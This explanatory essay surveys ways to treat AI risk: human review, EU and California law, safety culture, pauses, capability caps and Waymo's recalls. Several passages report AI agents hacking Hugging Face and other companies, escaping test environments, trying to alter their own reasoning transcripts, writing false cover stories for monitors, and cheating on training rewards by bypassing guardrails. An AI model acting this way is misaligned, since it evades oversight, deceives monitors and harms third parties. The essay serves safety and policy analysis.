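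The cheapest way to cut the cost of reviews, and the easiest to hide, is to shorten them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, though some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find serious errors. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, but not how many errors they caught. At 15 seconds per claim, the insurer would need only seven reviewers on duty instead of 56, and it could still tell its customers that a person checks every decision.

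Reviewing fewer claims properly is usually better. Reviewing a random tenth of the claims takes about nine employees. They will catch at most a tenth of the errors, but if they recognise the errors they see, they will find about 30 a month, enough for the insurer to notice if the error rate doubles. The same nine employees could instead review the 1,000 riskiest claims each day. If those contain half of the errors, the reviewers could catch five times as many.

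A risk ranking is likely to miss the harms that make the best case for human oversight. The flood claim would look routine, because the rules make a claim without receipts easy to refuse. An insurer that ranks claims should therefore have its reviewers spend some of their time on a random sample of claims, and let customers who appeal go straight to a person.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European legislators accepted much of this case. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider builds some of them into the system and may leave others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

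- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 applies from the same postponed dates as Article 9.

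The law's strongest requirements are that overseers have expertise and the power to stop the system. It sets no minimum time per review or minimum share of decisions to review, so a deployer could formally meet much of Article 14 while giving its staff 15 seconds per case. Gaube and colleagues expect compliance to be difficult to test because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements.

Ben Green, a critic whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, goes further, arguing that people cannot do what such policies expect of them and that the policies help governments justify faulty algorithms. Several studies have indeed found that overseers miss errors. Green would make institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main check on these systems. His objection is strong against a law that merely puts a person at the end of the process, but weaker against systemic and compliance oversight, in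 which the organisation looks for patterns and can withdraw the system.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

People's ability to stop an AI system also depends on the system. An insurer can switch off its claims software, but an agent with broad access to computers might evade the people trying to control it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the incident "a warning shot".

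That September, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, which protects people's ability to intervene. They must also communicate in ways people can understand. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that they may not hide their reasoning. These last two rules make monitoring easier.

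The code also counts any violation of its rules as a failure, even if the model finishes its task. For example, a coding agent that needs a password to finish a job, but has no permission to use it, should fail the task and leave the next step to a person. If developers reward an agent only for finished work, it has an incentive to treat a reviewer as an obstacle. This rule is meant to remove that incentive, though some jobs will stay unfinished until someone is free to deal with them.

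In risk treatment terms, training a model to follow the code is a technical fix meant to make human oversight possible. It also fits the company's wider plans, since Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a preference for systems that work within limits, tend towards particular domains and are not highly autonomous. Microsoft invited public comments on the draft code for six weeks and planned to use it in training afterwards, so the draft is no evidence that a model will obey the code under pressure. Even a model that always accepts shutdown will carry on with a harmful task until somebody notices and tells it to stop.

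## The case for changing the organisation

A person who can stop an AI system will do so only if she is paying attention, recognises the problem and expects her managers to back her. Whether she meets these conditions depends on how the organisation divides up work, what it rewards and how its managers respond to bad news. Restrictions depend on the same things, since one person sets a coding agent's permissions and another grants exceptions. People who would start by changing the organisation therefore argue that the effectiveness of restrictions and reviewers depends on the people who maintain them.

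Supporters of organisational change also argue that after an accident caused by a broken part or an operator's mistake, investigators often find that people inside the organisation already knew of the danger, but nobody with the power to act did so. They base this claim on nuclear power, spaceflight and other hazardous industries, and think AI companies are repeating the pattern.

### Chernobyl and the origin of "safety culture"

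In April 1986 a test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station destroyed one of its reactors. That August, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the cause was an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators and by those who authorised the test. The safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible. Their report on the meeting introduced the term "safety culture".

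The advisers later revised their account of the causes based on new evidence, including the findings of two Soviet committees. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes a reactor that was very hard to run safely at low power. The design documents stated that more steam in the core would slow the reaction, but at the time of the accident it sped the reaction up. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and a fully withdrawn rod could briefly strengthen the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rod began to fall. With some instruments switched off, operators had to rely mainly on experience and intuition.

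In the foreword, the agency's director general also lists organisational causes. Experience from running reactors did not reach the people who needed it. Designers, builders, operators and regulators communicated poorly, and lines of responsibility were unclear. He calls these shortcomings "critical factors" in the events that led to the accident. Communication matters because operators cannot allow for a flaw that nobody has explained to them.

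The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) gave the first full definition of safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the agency had widened this to protection and safety in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiological protection. Because the definition is about attention, an organisation can follow all its procedures and still fall short, for example if a reviewer completes a required check by clicking "approve" after three seconds.

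In the advisers' account, managers supply the framework and staff respond to it. Managers state that safety can override production, avoid basing rewards on output alone, and set up a separate unit that checks safety practices and reports to senior management. Staff ask what could go wrong before they start a task, and stop to think when something unexpected happens. The advisers predicted that every organisation would say it already did all this, so they added questions that are harder to answer with a slogan, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available.

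### How organisations get used to danger

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had launched it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, uses her study as one of its main cases. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that it was more dangerous to launch below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but NASA launched anyway because of pressures within the agency and its contractor. Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad follows from it.

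Sensible people can fall into this. Suppose a company's rules require full testing before the coding agent's changes go live, and busy engineers start to skip the tests. Each skipped test has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a serious outage. There is an 82% chance that the first 100 skipped tests cause no serious outage, in which case the engineers will probably come to regard the rule as a formality. If they go on to skip 1,000, the chance of at least one serious outage is 86%. The engineers did look at the evidence, but they greatly overestimated its strength. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, 100 uneventful cases rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

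Research on "high-reliability organisations" examines why some operators of hazardous systems, such as aircraft carriers, have so few accidents. According to a summary by Kroll and colleagues, these organisations can perform safely even with unreliable equipment because they actively manage its weaknesses. They treat small anomalies as information about the state of the system, value maintenance as well as innovation, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame. In such a company, staff would have discussed the first skipped test even if nothing had broken.

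High-reliability organisations may create partial overlaps between people's responsibilities so that people can check each other independently. This seems to conflict with the IAEA's advice that nuclear managers should remove overlaps, but an organisation can follow both if several people check and only one decides.

Some researchers doubt that more checking helps. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued that accidents are a normal product of complex systems and that extra controls add complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who replies that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A control that people add after an incident and never revisit may well make things worse.

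### Six failings that recur across disasters

Kroll and colleagues identify six organisational failings in past disasters and find each of them in AI development. The table gives one example of each.

| Failing | Example from the past | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Knowledge of Challenger's safe temperature range did not reach everyone who needed it | Developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
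| Bad incentives | Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new part of its 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion, and later lost it | Companies release test versions that others then depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying test result | Research on harms goes through lawyers and public relations staff |
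| Safe parts mistaken for a safe system | Chernobyl's components behaved as designed, but interacted disastrously | Companies rely on filters and certified models instead of managing the whole system |
| Pushing responsibility down | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed someone its software had failed to recognise | A nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's bad advice |

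A bank's internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the model behind the test, and the bank went on taking more risk than it could bear. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed it. An AI developer could do the same by redefining a danger threshold after its model has crossed it.

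The six failings are a good guide to what to look for in an AI company, but they are weak evidence of how much each one matters. The paper works backwards from disasters, so it cannot show how many rushed companies with poor incentives never had one. Whether a better safety culture lowers accident rates is a separate question.

Kroll and colleagues also reject the debate about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from harms in real systems. The six failings do not depend on that view. A developer that fears losing control of a future model also needs employees who will report strange behaviour and managers who will delay a release because of it.

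### Practices, and why culture cannot be installed

The paper recommends several practices from high-risk industries, including appointing critics to question safety claims and identify how failures could occur. In experiments, appointed devil's advocates have had little effect when colleagues saw their dissent as a formality. A critic therefore needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

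Another practice is traceability, keeping records that link a system's design and behaviour to the decisions behind them. After an accident, investigators can use these records to find out who chose a setting and why. In a "premortem", a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Kroll and colleagues also call for more diverse teams, since people with different backgrounds notice different hazards. For example, most pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are far less accurate on darker skin, an error that earlier studies had judged acceptable. Kroll and colleagues concede that the link between diversity and safety needs more empirical study.

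The paper opens its recommendations with a warning that none of these practices works on its own. It argues that culture only makes certain actions possible, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, whereas engineers tend to treat it as something to install, like an operating system. Whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already accepted a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. If managers reopen that question every time, the person who raised the concern will usually be arguing against a deadline.

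Reliability engineers at large internet companies already settle such arguments in advance by setting an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. For instance, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the company postpones new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and they have to account for it afterwards.

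An error budget works partly because the company loses money and reputation when it has an outage. The company may lose much less when its system harms other people, so it has less reason to hold itself to such a limit. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulators.

### What a company can do

Much of what these writers recommend for improving safety culture consists of decisions that a company can take this month. The first is to name an owner for each risk. If a coding agent might delete customer records, one manager should answer for that risk and have the authority to reduce the agent's access. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with such authority in the published safety frameworks. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*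 (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued for a chief AI officer in every organisation whose AI could cause harm. That officer would probably be too far from daily work to own every risk, but could make sure that each has an owner.

Junior staff also need authority to stop work. A new engineer who sees the agent behaving strangely should be able to suspend it without asking the manager whose deadline is at stake, and should not be penalised for a false alarm. If each stop costs €2,000 in lost work and one in 20 prevents a loss of €100,000, then 20 stops cost €40,000 and save €100,000. The policy saves €60,000 overall even though 19 of the 20 alarms are false, and a manager who judged engineers by their false alarms would end it.

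Most worries are too vague to justify stopping anything, but staff still need a way to report them to somebody who can look into them. At the same workshop, the management scholar Amy Edmondson listed reasons people keep quiet, including steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks, a workplace psychologist, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can also discourage them from reporting accidents. Reporting without punishment can still leave room for discipline, which the IAEA accepts for gross negligence or repeated deficiency as long as managers do not apply it in a way that encourages staff to hide errors.

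Some of the most useful reports are about near misses, in which harm could have happened but did not. If the agent tries to delete a table and fails only because it lacks permission, the company learns something about the agent without losing the table. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they show a trend sooner. A company will learn little from them if it records only that the safeguard worked.

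Internal auditors check whether people follow the rules. They can compare the agent's actual permissions with the approved list, or measure how long reviewers spend on each change. Auditors should not report to the manager whose product they audit.

Finally, the board has to hear the results. The IAEA expects safety to be an important item at board meetings. An AI company's board could review the exceptions granted since the last meeting, the near misses and the warnings that managers overruled. The person presenting them should not need the head of product to approve the presentation.

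### What the EU Code of Practice and SB 53 require

Two legal texts turn parts of this list into duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its official page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is binding. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

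The organisational duties in the Code are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table compares them with SB 53.

| Measure | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each risk | Largely: executives who run research or products own the risks these create, and assign parts to managers below them | No: the developer describes its own governance practices |
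| Authority for junior staff to stop work | No such duty | No such duty |
| Reporting without punishment | Partly: working channels and non-retaliation are examples of a healthy risk culture | Yes, for certain reports and employees |
| Review of near misses | Partly: near misses can trigger a new assessment | No general duty |
| Internal audit | Yes, or an equivalent | No |
| Board hears bad news | Yes: a board committee or independent body oversees risk management and receives assurance reports | Partly: directors see whistleblowers' reports every quarter |

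The Code is more detailed about structure than about culture. Besides the executives responsible for the risks, another executive must monitor how the company manages them, and may not also run research or product development. Companies must give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A company that adopts the whole structure is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly, though it may choose another that serves the same purpose. A company "will promote a healthy risk culture", but the Code lists anonymous staff surveys and protection from retaliation only as examples of what that looks like.

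SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowing. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe a catastrophic danger exists, a developer may not retaliate against them for reporting it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

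The protection has limits, however. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of the law, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it is unclear who counts as covered. The danger must also be "specific and substantial", and a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An engineer's nagging doubt about a log file falls far short of this standard, yet it is the kind of report that high-reliability organisations try hardest to collect.

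Late amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The second change excludes many near misses. But developers must still report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

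SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its internal practices, and to follow it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, down from $10 million before the amendments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies power to check their claims. A company can limit its obligations by promising little, but a promise to let any engineer suspend a model, for example, would become legally enforceable once it was in the framework.

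### The objection from the hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers can object that most of these measures rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, because they need continuing effort from people. A company that spends money on reporting channels could have used it to remove an AI agent's access to the customer database.

Supporters reply that the hierarchy compares ways to control a hazard, while the organisation decides which of them to use and whether to keep them working. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful actions, so that ten out of 1,000 get through. If engineers switch it off for a tenth of the time because it slows them down, nine get through while it is on and 100 while it is off. The total of 109 is about eleven times as many as before. A later report, the IAEA's *INSAG 15*, accordingly calls engineered safeguards essential and the commitment of the workforce "equally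 important". This is the judgement of experienced people and is not based on measuring the two against each other.

This reply justifies using organisational measures to support stronger controls, but not to replace them. Kroll and colleagues agree with the hierarchy that the best outcome is a design that removes the hazard. Chernobyl fits both arguments. Better emergency rods might have saved the reactor even with the same managers and operators, but somebody had to know that the rods were dangerous and have the power to replace them. A company that can withdraw a password should do so before training people to be careful with it.

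Organisational measures also depend on someone being able to detect the problem. Even when engineers speak freely and managers listen, they will release a flawed model if the flaw does not show up in any test or log.

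## The case for changing the system itself or not using it

Restriction, oversight and safety culture all depend on people being able to tell what a system is doing. Those who would change the system or not use it expect people to lose this ability with the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, quotes a researcher who predicts that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have already hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

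Deception would undo much of the benefit of layering safeguards. Suppose an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and a weekly audit each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the model can disguise 5% of its harmful actions so well that all three checks miss them, at least 50 in 1,000 get through, and a fourth check of the same kind would barely help.

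An insurer could accept that, because it can correct a wrong decision later. Where a single uncaught action could kill many people, supporters want to remove the danger through the system's design, hold the model back until safeguards exist, or limit how capable any model becomes, and many would do all three.

### Removing the hazard by design

The case for changing a system's design follows the hierarchy of controls, under which engineers should remove a dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on supervising it. Much of this work should happen during training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. Mills explains that more capable models also get better at earning those rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails.

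Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and some evidence suggests that flawed ones helped cause recent incidents. Both points come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Repairing a flawed environment removes a cause of bad behaviour from every copy of the next model, whereas a reviewer has to catch each instance of that behaviour separately.

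Developers could go further and leave out a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but the same skill helps both attackers and defenders find security flaws. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI kept this ability in its Astra model, trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring. These measures make the ability harder to misuse but do not remove the hazard.

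Mills reports that researchers have not yet found a technical solution for controlling the strongest models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others say companies should stop training new models entirely.

### Pausing until safeguards exist

OpenAI has already paused some of its training. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face in an attack that began during an internal test of their hacking skills. The company had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's monitoring then failed to flag what the agents were doing.

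On 18 August OpenAI said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

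These pauses show that a leading developer can stop temporarily without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that stopping makes a model safe. OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked another company, decided for itself when to resume, and had to stop again within six weeks. Supporters of a pause instead want a company to write down the conditions in advance and meet them before it trains the model.

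By November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released, according to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the tests, so Mills's account does not establish how dangerous the models are. Still, some of these people have first-hand knowledge of the models, and a safety culture is meant to ensure that such warnings are heard. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

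Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to halt training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but the promise was never much of a safeguard if the company could revise it.

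The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public protest on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre's own announcement identifies these pledges as the unilateral commitments to pause.

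*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include both the founder of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so signing the statement does not imply support for a halt to AI development. It is about Anthropic's conduct and contains no evidence on how dangerous the company's models are.

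### Why internal use is not avoidance

If a model seems too dangerous to release, a company can keep it for its own staff. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to do this with future models. Doing so restricts who may use the model but doesn't avoid the risk, because the company is still running it.

| Decision | Kind of treatment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
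| Never train the model | Avoidance | Somebody else trains a similar one |
| Train it, then keep it switched off | Avoidance of use only | Harm during training and testing, or theft of the model |
| Use it only inside the company | Restriction | All of the above, plus escape or sabotage during daily work |
| Let outsiders use it through narrow products | Restriction | All of the above, plus misuse by customers |

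Internal use keeps the model away from criminals and careless customers, but it does little to reduce the risk from a model that acts on its own, and a domain with few users may still give the model very wide powers. The Hugging Face hack took place before any release. Gioino writes that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

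An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Internal use also gives outsiders fewer chances to discover a fault.

### OpenAI's proposal to cap capability

A pause ends when the safeguards are ready, but on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman argued that safeguards may not be enough for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They wrote that even if developers align such a system perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

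Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

To measure capability they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces, then:

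loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Raising that probability to one in three lowers the perplexity to 3. Because lower perplexity is better, capping a model's capability by this measure means setting a minimum perplexity.

A cap is attractive because nobody has to predict which dangerous thing a model will do, or trust its behaviour in a safety test. But the proposal still lacks important details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

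### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks, summarised by 凤凰网, in using pretraining loss as the limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a cap based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

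The measure is also easy to cheat, because a developer can worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones.

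Kaplan's third worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

A rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models that anyone can download, Ivanov found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Those companies would also probably put more effort into post-training if pretraining were off limits, which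 would make the slowdown smaller.

Larsen and colleagues would welcome a cap anyway, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use. If the cap then ended, or somebody stole the methods, AI capability could jump. They propose limiting research on such methods too, which would be much harder to police than a single numerical cap.

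### Lost benefits and rivals who keep going

Changing an AI system or not using it means giving up some of its benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that proposes the limits, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mentions treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks. A model can still be useful to its developer without being released. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Deciding not to train a model gives up these internal uses as well.

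Whether a delay is worth the lost benefits depends on how much harm it could prevent. Suppose delaying AI by one year means losing one year of its benefits but lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would destroy more than 100 times the value of that year's benefits. People who take human extinction seriously will readily accept that it would. But the one percentage point is a guess, and if the delay didn't change the risk, the year's benefits would be lost for nothing.

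The other common objection is that a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the argument in Anthropic's policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer carry out research on safety. The argument is reasonable if the company is more careful than its rivals and needs the strongest models for that research. But each company can say the same about the others, and if they all act on it, none stops. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

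### Technical fixes also need people

Technical safeguards can fail for human reasons. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. If so, the necessary safeguards already existed, but people had chosen to leave them off. Better engineering would not have helped without a rule about when staff may disable a safeguard and someone to enforce it.

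People also have to check whether a technical fix has worked. After the hack, the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", Chan said. His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. A model that can deceive a reviewer can presumably also deceive the engineer who tests it after retraining, so the best argument against relying on supervision also counts against relying on a technical fix. Never building the model avoids this problem, but a pause or a cap only postpones it, because people must still judge when to resume or loosen the limit. OpenAI, for example, would base its first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

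## Do restrictions hold once a system is in use?

Anyone who pauses or restricts an AI system eventually has to decide when to loosen the limit. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced that decision more than once in 2026, and its recall filings show unusually clearly how restrictions work in practice. The service provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo owns all the cars, so it can change the limits on roads and weather for the whole fleet within a day. Developers of general-purpose models mostly restrict who can use a model and what they can ask it to do, and it is much harder to find out whether those restrictions hold.

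### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that floodwater swept a Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio and that Waymo suspended its service there in late April. This was probably the same car.

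Waymo tightened its operational domain the same day, as quickly as supporters of restriction say an operator can. It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy was the restriction itself, which Waymo had already applied to every vehicle, so no car had to visit a garage. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

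A month later, on 20 May, the same kind of failure occurred when an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo said the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued a flood alert and before the company's own triggers could take effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

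The April restriction relied on forecasts, which are only an indirect sign that a car is about to leave its domain. The car detected the water itself, a direct sign, but did not respond properly. Keeping cars away from predicted floods does not fix that fault, which still matters in any flood that nobody predicts. If alerts arrive in time for nine out of ten dangerous floods, the restriction removes about 90% of the exposure, but the cars behave as badly as before in the tenth. That is a large reduction in risk for a day's work, though Waymo still needed to fix the software.

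### Construction zones and the return to freeways

Closures on freeways (motorways) caused more trouble. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have used a map to keep its cars out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

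On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation is more worrying for designers of operational domains, because software can recognise that a lane is closed and still enter it if it treats the closure as one factor among several instead of as a limit.

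Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June they began to receive new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The remedy combined a technical fix, a better-enforced restriction and more human oversight, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

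Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the software and four days before the last ones did. It may have kept cars that did not yet have the software off freeways. Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July, so the cars may not have carried passengers on freeways in the first weeks.

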